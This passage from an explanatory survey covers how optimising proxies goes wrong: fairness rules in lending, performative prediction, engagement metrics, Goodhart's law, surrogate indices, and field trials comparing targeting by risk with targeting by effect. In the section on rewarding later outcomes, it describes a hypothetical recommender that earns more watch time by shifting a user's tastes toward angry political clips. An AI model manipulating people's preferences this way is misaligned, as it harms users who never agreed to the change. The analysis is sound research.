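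A smaller increase would have helped, since group A does best with 30 loans. Liu, Dean and colleagues show that equal approval rates can raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average score. The same is true of *equal opportunity*, which requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, and neither rule is better in every population.

They also ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing black and white borrowers. Equal approval rates lowered the black group's average score when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. Equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation caused no such decline at either ratio. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the gains and losses of points are assumed, so the simulation can't show what a fairness rule did to actual borrowers.

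The result is more favourable to fairness rules if the lender underestimates how likely group A is to repay. The lender then starts by lending the group too little, so a fairness rule can increase lending by more before it does harm.

Liu, Dean and colleagues propose maximising the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would make 30 loans to group A and earn €1,000 less profit than it would without any rule. But it would need to estimate how a loan affects people at each score, which is the problem described in the previous section. A person's score can also rise while they become worse off. Bruno, from the first section's table, could well gain points by repaying a loan that left him €120 poorer.

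Later work tries to learn the delayed impact from data. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a classification method whose user sets a tolerance, such as 5%, and proves that the chance of getting a classifier with an unfair long-term impact stays below that tolerance.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Lenders also retrain their models, and the new data reflect what the old model did. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears after a model with parameters $\theta$ goes into use. Retraining then means

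$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;E_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, so it fits the data that it produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that the candidate itself would produce:

$$\theta_{\text{PO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

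In the paper's example, a coin's bias depends on the forecast, and the same model can describe lending. Suppose half the borrowers are risky and half are safe, and if everyone paid the same interest, 70% of the risky ones and 30% of the safe ones would miss a payment. The lender charges more interest to people with a higher predicted risk, which makes them more likely to miss a payment. For every 10 percentage points the prediction is above 50%, the true risk rises by 2 points, and it falls by the same amount for every 10 points below 50%, because the interest is lower.

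The first model predicts that 70% of risky borrowers will miss a payment. Once the lender uses that prediction to set interest rates, 74% of them do. The retrained model predicts 74%, after which 74.8% miss a payment. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 75%.

| Model | Prediction for risky borrowers | Share who miss a payment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
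| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated, partly because its predictions helped bring about the outcomes they forecast. The optimal model overstates the risk but has a smaller error, because its exaggerated predictions lead to more extreme interest rates, which make it easier to tell who will miss a payment. A lender that fully accounted for the model's effects but still minimised squared error would push more high-risk borrowers into arrears.

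A performatively optimal model is therefore only as desirable as the loss it minimises. Neither definition measures whether borrowers are better off, and accuracy alone can't show it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. The radiotherapy model in the previous section had a similar problem, because the deaths it caused were consistent with its ranking of patients.

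Whether retraining settles down depends on how strongly the model affects the data. Perdomo and colleagues use three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change.
- $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

They prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, the models converge to a single stable one. In the lending example, each round shrinks the gap to the stable model to a fifth of its size. The distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. So when people barely react to predictions, ordinary retraining reduces the loss nearly as well as any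 other method. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

Traffic forecasts show how that can happen. Suppose all drivers avoid a road if an app gives at least a 50% chance of a jam, and all take it otherwise. If the app forecasts a jam, the road stays clear. The retrained model then forecasts a clear road, so the road jams, and retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever. The forecast with the smallest squared error is exactly 50%, even though the road is then clear every day.

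Most convergence results since 2020 rule out such jumps by assuming that similar models lead to similar data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often apply a threshold to a prediction. If many of a lender's applicants have nearly the same score, a tiny change in the model can move all of them across the threshold.

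The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the smoothness assumption also takes the place of any explanation of why people react. Other models start from people's goals. For instance, applicants may open or close credit lines to look safer, up to the point where the effort outweighs the benefit of a better score. Such models can predict reactions to an untried rule, but only if they correctly describe people's goals and the effort that changing their behaviour takes.

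### Longer sessions and less satisfied users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a detailed account of what people want. The platform in its model has no profit motive. It tries to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model each user as having two decision processes. *System 1* is impulsive, and each item has probability $p$ of making it go straight on to the next. *System 2* looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform, but it can end a session only when system 1 is inactive. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. They call $p$ *moreishness*, as with crisps that people keep eating after they have had enough.

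While system 2 is interested, each item gives the user an average value $v$ and takes time worth $W$. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability $q$. This first phase therefore lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Then system 1 may keep the session going for another $p/(1-p)$ items, which cost the user time and give nothing back. Adding the phases gives

$$\text{benefit}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \text{length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

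If the benefit would be negative, the user doesn't visit, and both numbers are zero. With $v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, making the content more moreish has this effect:

| Moreishness $p$ | Average items per session | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Above 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that, when content varies only in moreishness (how strongly it draws users to keep consuming), the content that produces the longest sessions gives users no benefit. A platform guided by session length would therefore see sessions grow steadily longer until its users suddenly left.

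An experiment on session length can't distinguish this from a real improvement. If sessions average 5 items and there is no moreishness, a platform could double their length by raising $q$ to 0.9, which would also double the user's benefit to 20, or by raising $p$ to 0.83, which would halve the benefit to 5.

Moreish content can be good for the user, because it may also be more enjoyable. If $v$ rises linearly with $p$, the user's benefit in this example climbs from 10 to about 11.5 at $p=0.55$, then falls to zero at $p=0.94$, where sessions are longest. A platform can also lengthen sessions with content that holds system 2's interest for longer but gives less value per item, such as ten instructional videos where a single short one would have been enough. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that whenever the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises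 benefit, at least one of these two mechanisms is present. They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly best for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

A platform could use surveys to find out which situation it is in. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform could also ask users how long they meant to stay. But if it only minimised unwanted time, it could achieve a perfect score by driving all its users away.

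The model assumes that users correctly foresee their average benefit, so nobody keeps coming back at a loss. If people underestimate how long they will stay, they might continue to visit when $p$ is above 0.91, and the platform wouldn't see the sudden exit that would otherwise warn it. The section on platforms' own reports covers how often real platforms have traded later use for short-run engagement.

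### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

Platforms can also optimise a weighted sum of several measures, as described earlier. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if the sum still leaves out something people value. Its example has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, but the platform's proxy includes only the first two. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four values at 100.

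Suppose the first two attributes start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility also rises at first, because the platform began with more diversity than was ideal, but then falls below its starting level. Early gains are therefore weak evidence that further optimisation will help.

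Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Here that value is zero, which limits the damage. They also give two conditions under which utility eventually falls below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that some omitted attribute can become bad enough before it reaches its minimum. The theorem concerns optimisation that continues indefinitely. A platform that stopped midway would get the best possible result, but the proof doesn't establish when to stop.

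One remedy is to forbid any change in the omitted attributes. Any gain in the proxy then also raises utility, but such a gain may be impossible. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of attention, so the platform would stay at a utility of 16.

Another remedy is to update the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of the limited resource spent on it, which here is $1/(2s)$ for an attribute with value $s$. Revenue and engagement quality start with sensitivities of 0.5 and the other two attributes with 0.07, so the platform's proxy is right at first. At the midpoint all four sensitivities are equal, and the platform should stop. Staff have to observe well-being and react before the system moves too far. If the platform left well-being out of the proxy because nobody could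 measure it, staff can't calculate its sensitivity either.

This is one form of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes from Manheim and Garrabrant a division into at least four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus some error, so selecting on it also selects for error. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets some tall people who play badly.
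- *Extremal*: the relationship holds only over the usual range. An hour of viewing may mean that someone enjoyed the videos, while fourteen hours may mean that something is wrong.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. A college that pays students to sign in at lectures raises recorded attendance without raising grades.
- *Adversarial*: other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. Borrowers who learn how a lender scores them can make themselves look safer without becoming safer.

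How much harm the error does depends on how often it is very large. Suppose a video's score is its quality plus an error, and quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error follows the same curve, a video that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and higher scores always mean better videos on average. If instead the error is 0 for 999 videos in every 1,000 and 10 for the remaining one, a score of 2 almost certainly means a quality of 2. But nearly every video that scores above 5 does so because of the error, and the average quality of these videos is about 0, no better than a random choice.

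El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* form of the law, where optimising the measure too far does not advance the goal, from a *strong* form, where it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how common very large gaps are. Ordinary test data may contain few large gaps, so a measure can correlate well with the goal in testing but fail among the items with the highest scores.

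### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

An organisation that cares about the long run could wait for long-run data, but few will wait a year to judge every change. A *surrogate index* offers a shortcut. Analysts take past records and learn to predict a long-run outcome $Y$, such as whether a user is still active after a year, from short-run measures $S$, such as visits in the first week. Write $h(S)=E[Y\mid S]$ for that prediction. They then run a short experiment, with $T=1$ for users who get the change and $T=0$ for the rest, and estimate the long-run effect as

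$$E[h(S)\mid T=1]-E[h(S)\mid T=0]$$

This is correct if users are assigned at random and two further conditions hold. First, the short-run measures $S$ must capture the change's whole effect on $Y$, so that once we know $S$, knowing whether a user got the change adds no information about $Y$. Second, the relationship between $S$ and $Y$ in the past records must hold for the people in the experiment. Then $E[Y\mid S,T]=h(S)$, and averaging $h(S)$ over each group gives the true long-run means.

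Suppose 80% of users who visit often in their first week stay for a year, compared with 40% of the others. A new feature raises the share of frequent visitors from 50% to 60%, so the index predicts that retention will rise from 60% to 64%. But if the feature works by making the videos harder to stop watching, frequent visitors may tire of the platform and only 70% of them stay. Retention would then fall to 58%. The index gets the direction wrong because the feature also affects retention in a way that the number of visits doesn't capture.

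Adding measures such as survey answers or complaints can capture more of the effect. But a short experiment cannot show that the measures capture all of it, because that requires data on $Y$. An organisation can follow some old experiments for a year and check whether the index would have predicted their results. If it would have, that is good evidence that the index works for similar changes, but weaker evidence that it works for a new kind of feature. The check also becomes less reliable once developers optimise the index, since they will tend to find changes that raise first-week visits without keeping people for longer. In lending, early repayment is a similar stand-in for a customer's long-run value, and a later section examines how well it works.

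### Rewarding a system for later outcomes

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system to choose actions that maximise a total reward over time, usually

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\dots$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma=0$ this is the one-step objective again. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the expensive loan at the start of this section would no longer look profitable, because the €60 of lost business would count against it. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that apply this idea to delayed impact. They estimate the impact by reweighting later data to match the decisions that a new policy would make, and then use the estimate as a reward. If the later data record only credit scores, though, the reward still omits everything else that happens to the borrower.

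A longer horizon can also reward a system for changing its users, a concern raised by Krueger and colleagues in 2020 and Carroll and colleagues in 2022. Suppose someone would watch 10 minutes a day if the platform showed them science videos, or 8 minutes if it showed them angry political clips. After a week of political clips, their tastes change and they would watch 20 minutes of them a day. A system that maximises today's watch time shows science videos every day and gets 300 minutes in a month. A system that maximises the month's total shows political clips from the start and gets 516. The second system gets more watch time because it changed what the person likes, and its reward doesn't depend on whether the person would have agreed to that change beforehand.

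Asking people afterwards doesn't settle whether a change in their tastes was good, because they answer according to their new tastes. Judging by their old tastes would count against a platform that gradually taught someone to enjoy chess, and so would a rule against any change in preferences. The designers therefore have to decide which changes are acceptable and estimate what people would have come to like without the recommendations.

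A one-step system can still change people's tastes by accident, even though its training doesn't reward it for doing so. The company may reward such changes through the way it selects models. If staff train several one-step models, test each for a month and keep the one with the most watch time, they will favour whichever model happened to change its users' tastes in ways that increased watch time.

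## Field experiments that compare targeting by risk with targeting by effect

Targeting by risk and targeting by effect choose the same people when those with the worst prospects also gain most from help. Whether they do depends on the kind of help, so it has to be tested empirically. Researchers have used randomised trials to compare the two rules for student aid reminders, offers to customers who might leave, and cash grants to poor households.

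A single trial can test many rules, even ones that nobody has put into practice. Suppose a college sends reminders to a random half of its students. A rule such as "contact the students least likely to apply" would select some students who did get a reminder and pass over some who didn't. Their results show what the rule would have achieved. Let $\pi(X)$ be 1 if the rule selects a student with characteristics $X$ and 0 if not, let $T$ be 1 for students who got a reminder, and let $p$ be the chance of getting one. The average outcome under the rule is

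$$E\left[\pi(X)\,\frac{T}{p}\,Y+(1-\pi(X))\,\frac{1-T}{1-p}\,Y\right]$$

Students whose treatment went against the rule add nothing to this average, and dividing by $p$ and $1-p$ makes up for their absence.

### Who responds to a reminder?

American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, tested reminders on community college students who hadn't renewed by February. The control group got the colleges' usual emails. Through the spring, the other students also got emails and texts that linked to the form, gave the opening hours of an office that could help, and warned that college would probably cost more without aid.

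Athey and colleagues report that the reminders raised the share of students who applied by the June deadline by an average of 6.4 percentage points among 25,167 students in 2017 (from 37% to 43%) and 12.1 points among 40,638 students in 2018 (from 38% to 50%). The researchers then asked which students a college should contact if it could contact only some of them. They used the 2017 data for this because only 14% of the 2018 students were in the control group.

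To target by risk, they trained a model on the control group to predict who would apply without a reminder, and selected the students with the lowest chances. To target by effect, they used a *causal forest*. This method draws 3,000 random samples of students and builds a decision tree on each. A tree divides the students by facts such as age, grades or credits earned, and chooses the divisions that make the estimated effect of the reminder differ most between groups. For a new student with characteristics $x$, each past student $i$ then gets a weight $w_i(x)$, which is larger the more often the trees put the two of them in the same final group. The estimated effect is

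$$\hat\tau(x)=\frac{\sum_{T_i=1}w_i(x)Y_i}{\sum_{T_i=1}w_i(x)}-\frac{\sum_{T_i=0}w_i(x)Y_i}{\sum_{T_i=0}w_i(x)}$$

or the weighted application rate of similar students who got reminders, minus that of similar students who didn't.

The researchers built each rule on nine tenths of the students and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. The table shows the results of contacting half the students. The figures marked "about" are simple calculations from the paper's estimates.

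| Who gets reminders | Share of all students who apply on time | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to apply | about 38.5% | under a third |
| A random half | about 40% | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects, by causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half chosen by a simpler model of effects | about 41.7% | 75% |
| Everybody | about 43.4% | 100% |

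Targeting by risk did worse than picking students at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text message helps people who are already close to applying and rarely persuades the rest. In spring 2017, nearly a third of the students also weren't enrolled at the participating colleges, and reminders had a smaller effect on those who had dropped out. A model that selects students who are unlikely to apply will probably pick many who have dropped out.

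The causal forest beat random choice, but its estimates were noisy, like those from the tutoring lottery in an earlier section. It also overestimated how much effects differed between groups of students. When it predicted a 10-point difference between two groups' effects, the true difference was about 5.5 to 8 points.

The simpler model that did better has the form

$$P(Y=1\mid x,T)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(x)-\beta T}}$$

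Here $\alpha(x)$ comes from the same prediction of who would apply without a reminder. The reminder's effect on the log odds, $\beta$, is the same for everyone, so it is the only number about the reminder that has to be estimated from the data. As an earlier section showed, a reminder that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor (about 1.3 in 2017) helps students with middling chances most, so the model ranks them first for contact. In this trial, it put the students least likely to apply at the bottom of the ranking.

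The best rule therefore relied mainly on the same prediction that had done so badly when used to target by risk. Contacting the students *most* likely to apply also worked fairly well, and beat the causal forest when the college contacted a large share of students. But nobody could have known before the trial whether to start with the most or the least likely applicants.

Athey and colleagues also built a hybrid of the two models of effects. It replaces $\beta$ with

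$$\beta+\beta_f\,\tilde f(x)+\beta_g\,\tilde g(x)$$

where $\tilde f$ is the log odds of applying without a reminder and $\tilde g$ is the forest's estimate of the effect, converted to log odds. If the forest's estimates are mostly noise, fitting the model should bring $\beta_g$ close to zero, and if they are good, the model can rely on them. On the real data the hybrid did about as well as the simpler model or slightly worse. In simulations where effects varied three times as much between students, the causal forest did best and the hybrid matched it. Halving the number of students made the forest do comparatively worse.

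The 95% confidence intervals for the share of the gain were 67% to 84% for the simpler model and 60% to 77% for the causal forest. They overlap, so the simpler model's advantage is less certain than the failure of targeting by risk. Targeting also mattered little in practice, because reminders are cheap and didn't seem to discourage anyone, so a college could text everybody and get the whole gain. Targeting well would mainly spare some students texts that don't help them.

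### Offers that make customers leave

Picking the wrong people is more serious when the action can backfire. Companies often try to reduce *churn*, the loss of customers, by predicting who is about to leave and making them an offer. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) compares this practice with targeting by effect.

The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility* describes the two field experiments behind the paper. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. In each case, Ascarza used the results to model how customers' responses depended on their past behaviour and other records. A company using her method would first make the offer to a random sample of customers, then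 use the results to decide which of the remaining customers to contact.

Targeting by effect produced churn rates 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower than targeting by risk. In some cases, making the offer to the customers most likely to leave increased churn. *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (Grewal, 2019) explains that these comparisons are simulations on the data from the two experiments. The companies didn't run the two targeting rules side by side.

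An offer can increase churn if it prompts people to reconsider a service they were paying for out of habit. Another field experiment, *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, found that 10% of customers who were recommended cheaper plans left within three months, compared with 6% of the control group. Suppose an offer raises one customer's chance of leaving from 50% to 55% and lowers another's from 15% to 8%. A perfect risk model would choose the first customer, and the company would lose more people on average than if it had done nothing.

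Churn is also an imperfect measure of what a company cares about. It treats a customer who spends €5 a month the same as one who spends €100, and it leaves out the cost of the gifts. A company that wanted to increase profit would have to estimate the gifts' effect on profit. That would require a larger trial, because amounts of money usually vary more than a yes-or-no outcome.

### Notifications for people who would have come anyway

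Instagram switched from predicting an outcome to estimating an effect for one type of notification, a daily digest of stories that a user could view. According to Meta, which owns Instagram, the app had used a model to predict how likely each person was to click on the digest, and didn't send the digest if the chance was too low. This raised the average click rate, but many digests went to very active users, who would have seen the stories anyway.

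Suppose Hana opens Instagram on 95% of days with or without a digest, and clicks on half the digests she gets. Ivan opens it on 30% of days without a digest and 38% with one, and clicks on a tenth of the digests he gets. The click model sends the digest to Hana, although the digest only increases how often Ivan opens Instagram.

Dropping digests for all active users wouldn't have solved the problem, because some of them might be active only because of the digests. Instagram's engineers therefore ran an experiment that dropped each eligible notification with a probability of 50%. They used the results to train a neural network to estimate

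$$P(\text{active}\mid\text{send})-P(\text{active}\mid\text{drop})$$

for each user. Instagram then sent the digests with the highest estimates. Because the estimates drifted over time, the engineers converted each one to a percentile, so that a fixed share of digests went out whatever the general level of the scores.

Meta reports that the new system sent substantially fewer notifications than the click model, with no decline in engagement. Neither this account nor a shorter one from Meta includes figures, so outsiders can't tell how large a decline the test could have detected. The new system also changed both the number of notifications and who got them. If most digests had little effect on anyone, dropping the same number at random might have worked just as well. A test that held the number fixed would have isolated the value of the effect model.

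The new target was still user activity, so a person who opens the app because of an unwelcome interruption counts as a success, just like someone who is glad of the reminder. Meta says the change improved users' experience, but it offers no survey or other direct measure of that. If people do prefer fewer notifications, they benefited because the old system was sending many that didn't serve Instagram's purpose. The model would not filter out notifications that annoyed people but brought them back to the app.

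### When the poorest gain least

For a company, sending an offer to someone who won't respond is a waste, but a charity or a government may have a reason to help the people in most need even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues quote guidance for American courts that gives priority for limited community resources to people "assessed as the least likely to succeed". They also describe a questionnaire that many American cities have used to direct scarce housing to the most vulnerable homeless people. Its results are associated with the risk of becoming homeless again, though the evidence is mixed, and that risk doesn't show how much each person would benefit from a given level of help.

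*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) measured how far the two aims conflict in a programme run by GiveDirectly, a charity co-founded by Niehaus that gives people cash. In randomly chosen villages in western Kenya, every household with a thatched roof received about $1,000, equal to 75% of average annual household spending, in three payments over eight months. Researchers surveyed households 9 to 31 months after the payments were due to start.

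Haushofer and colleagues used 16 facts about each of 4,749 households, such as its size and whether it included an elderly person, to predict how poor the household would be without the money and how much the money would change its situation. They then compared the half predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most, though some households were in both.

| Measure | Poorest half without the money, compared with average | Half that gains most without the money, compared with average | Extra gain from choosing the second group, as a share of the average gain |
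|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | −31% | +25% | 51% |
| Assets per person | −75% | +58% | 19% |
| Income per person | −43% | +9% | 18% |

The gains in the last column are for whole households. For consumption, the group that gained most gained 64% more than the poorest group, but it was already better off than average. Household size was by far the best predictor of both quantities. Larger households had more per person to begin with and gained more from the money, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business.

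Choosing the second group therefore maximises the total gain but leaves out many of the poorest people. Whether that is better depends on how much more an extra dollar is worth to a poor person than to a less poor one. Haushofer and colleagues express this as the value a person places on a gamble with equal chances of $0 and $100. A value of $50 means caring only about the average, and a lower value means more concern for the worst outcomes. They found that a planner who had to choose one group would prefer the one that gained most unless the planner valued the gamble at less than $36 to $38, depending on the measure. The published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), concludes that targeting by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

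That conclusion seems sensitive to how much more one values an extra dollar for a poorer person. If a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much, it is worth about 1.8 times as much to the poorest group as to the group that gains most, because the poorest group consumes 45% less per person. That difference slightly outweighs the other group's 64% larger gain. This calculation uses only group averages, whereas Haushofer and colleagues worked household by household and report similar results with a second welfare formula. Still, the calculation suggests that a planner could prefer to target the poorest half without holding very unusual values.

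The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Total food consumption rose about twice as much in the group that gained most as in the poorest group, but the two groups gained equally on an index of food security, built from questions such as how often family members skipped meals. Haushofer and colleagues prefer total consumption because every household got the same sum and a large family has to share it among more people. A charity that wants nobody to skip meals might reasonably choose the index instead, and would then have little reason to pass over the poorest.

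Unlike in the student aid trial, causal forests did better than the regressions the researchers tried. The households chosen with ordinary regression gained less than half as much as it predicted, and 20% less than those chosen with causal forests. The two trials' results are compatible because, in both, the method that estimated too much about individual effects from the data did badly. This regression estimated a separate coefficient for each fact and each pair of facts, with nothing to limit overfitting, while the simple model of student reminders estimated a single number for the effect.

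Haushofer and colleagues warn that giving money to the households that would gain most from it could deepen inequality. Households headed by widows, for example, seemed to gain less, and the researchers suggest that such households might need longer or different support. The trial only compared ways of distributing cash grants, so it can't show whether another kind of help would have done more for the poorest.

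In medicine, need and benefit often go together. Athey and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa that compares a "high-risk" approach to treating high blood pressure with a "high-benefit" approach. If a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, a patient with a 20% risk gains 5 percentage points and one with an 8% risk gains 2, so the first patient has priority under both approaches. The order can differ if the drug works better for some people than others. If it cuts the first patient's risk by a tenth and the second's by half, the gains are 2 and 4 points, so the second patient has priority under the high-benefit approach.

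The model from the student aid trial helps explain why targeting by risk can work well in one field and poorly in another. When help changes everyone's odds by the same factor, people gain most if their risk is near 50%. Heart attack risks are mostly well below that, so patients at higher risk gain more. The average risk of missing the aid deadline was 63%, so the students at highest risk would gain less than those closer to 50%.

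### Gains that may not last

Each of these comparisons depends on when the researchers measured the outcome. In the student aid trial, students could still apply after the deadline. Suppose reminders lead to 12 more on-time applications per 100 students among those with a middling chance of applying, but only 4 more per 100 among those unlikely to apply. If 9 of the 12 students would have applied after the deadline anyway, and none of the 4 would have, the reminders produce 3 additional applications per 100 in the first group and 4 in the second. It would then be better to contact the second group, even though it ranked last in the trial.

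A later outcome, such as staying in college, could change the ranking again. Athey and colleagues cite an experiment by Castleman and Page in which similar text messages raised the share of students who stayed in college through their second year by 14%. This average effect doesn't show whether the students who gain most by the deadline are also the ones whom reminders keep in college.

The Kenyan trial provides more evidence about timing, because the researchers randomly varied how long after the payments they surveyed each village. The average gains shrank somewhat over time, but households that would have been relatively well off even without the money continued to gain more from it than those that would have been poorer. The surveys covered nearly two years after the payments, which was too short a period to measure slower effects, such as those on children's later earnings.

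The retention and notification studies are weaker on this point. A gift may only postpone a customer's departure until the next renewal. A digest may bring someone back today and make them more likely to turn off all notifications next month, and Meta doesn't say how long it followed its users. (A later section covers Facebook's long-run test of sending fewer notifications.)

Organisations can often extend a trial with little extra work. The university could look up which of its 2017 students graduated and compare those who had been sent reminders with those who hadn't, as long as the control group didn't get the same reminders the following year. It would be harder to learn which *types* of student gained most in the long run, because so much else affects graduation that the estimates for each type would be even noisier than those for applications.

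Repeated use could also change how people respond. If a phone company offers extra credit every month to customers who tend to top up when they get an offer, those customers may learn to wait for it. They would then appear to be the most responsive customers in a trial of a single offer, and the company would keep paying them for top-ups they used to make without one.

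## Experiments on feeds ranked by engagement

Like Instagram's notification system, most social media feeds rely on records of what users do rather than what they say they want. They rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, and so treat a click or a reply as a sign that someone wants more of the same. Several research groups have tested this assumption by asking users what they want to see and comparing the answers with what their feeds contain.

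Even a weak correlation between engagement and what users value can affect the quality of a feed ranked by engagement. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) analyses this effect using covariances between properties of posts, such as predicted engagement and measures of quality. Suppose predicted engagement and value to users are both normally distributed, with a correlation of $\rho$. If a platform shows only the tenth of posts with the highest predicted engagement, those posts are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for engagement, and so $1.75\rho$ standard deviations above the mean for value. A correlation of 0.1 therefore makes the feed about 0.18 standard deviations better than a random selection of posts, and a correlation of −0.1 makes it worse by the same amount.

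### What Twitter users said about their tweets

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each participant, while an overlay hid the tweets from view. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

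The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow. If the tweets the algorithm selects are angrier than those in the chronological feed, the user's choice of accounts can't fully explain the anger. The table shows, in standard deviations, how Twitter's selection differed from the chronological feed.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
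| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in Twitter's selection was angrier than 68% of the tweets in the chronological one. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about their opponents (−0.17). Readers reported more of all four emotions, including happiness, with the algorithm's selection. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry, because platforms test whether their ranking brings users back.

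Overall, users were almost indifferent between the two selections, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological one. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A company that judged the two feeds by time spent would therefore have seen a clear improvement, even though users reported hardly any.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey from 2020, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey. Rating twenty tweets one by one is also different from scrolling past them. The results were similar when GPT-4 rated the tweets' emotions and hostility instead of the participants, so the participants' own biases probably don't explain the results. The baseline isn't fully independent of the algorithm, because the algorithm influences whom people follow and what authors write.

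Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, which they hadn't preregistered. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets for each participant, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's selection, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

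Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the opponents as before. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. A variant that used hostility to break ties did better, since it greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side.

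A platform couldn't copy this method directly, because the researchers ranked tweets by answers participants had already given, and a platform would have to predict those answers from the few surveys people fill in. The simulation also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. Civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce in that pool, and a platform with thousands of candidates might find enough of them.

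### Replies that users didn't mean as requests

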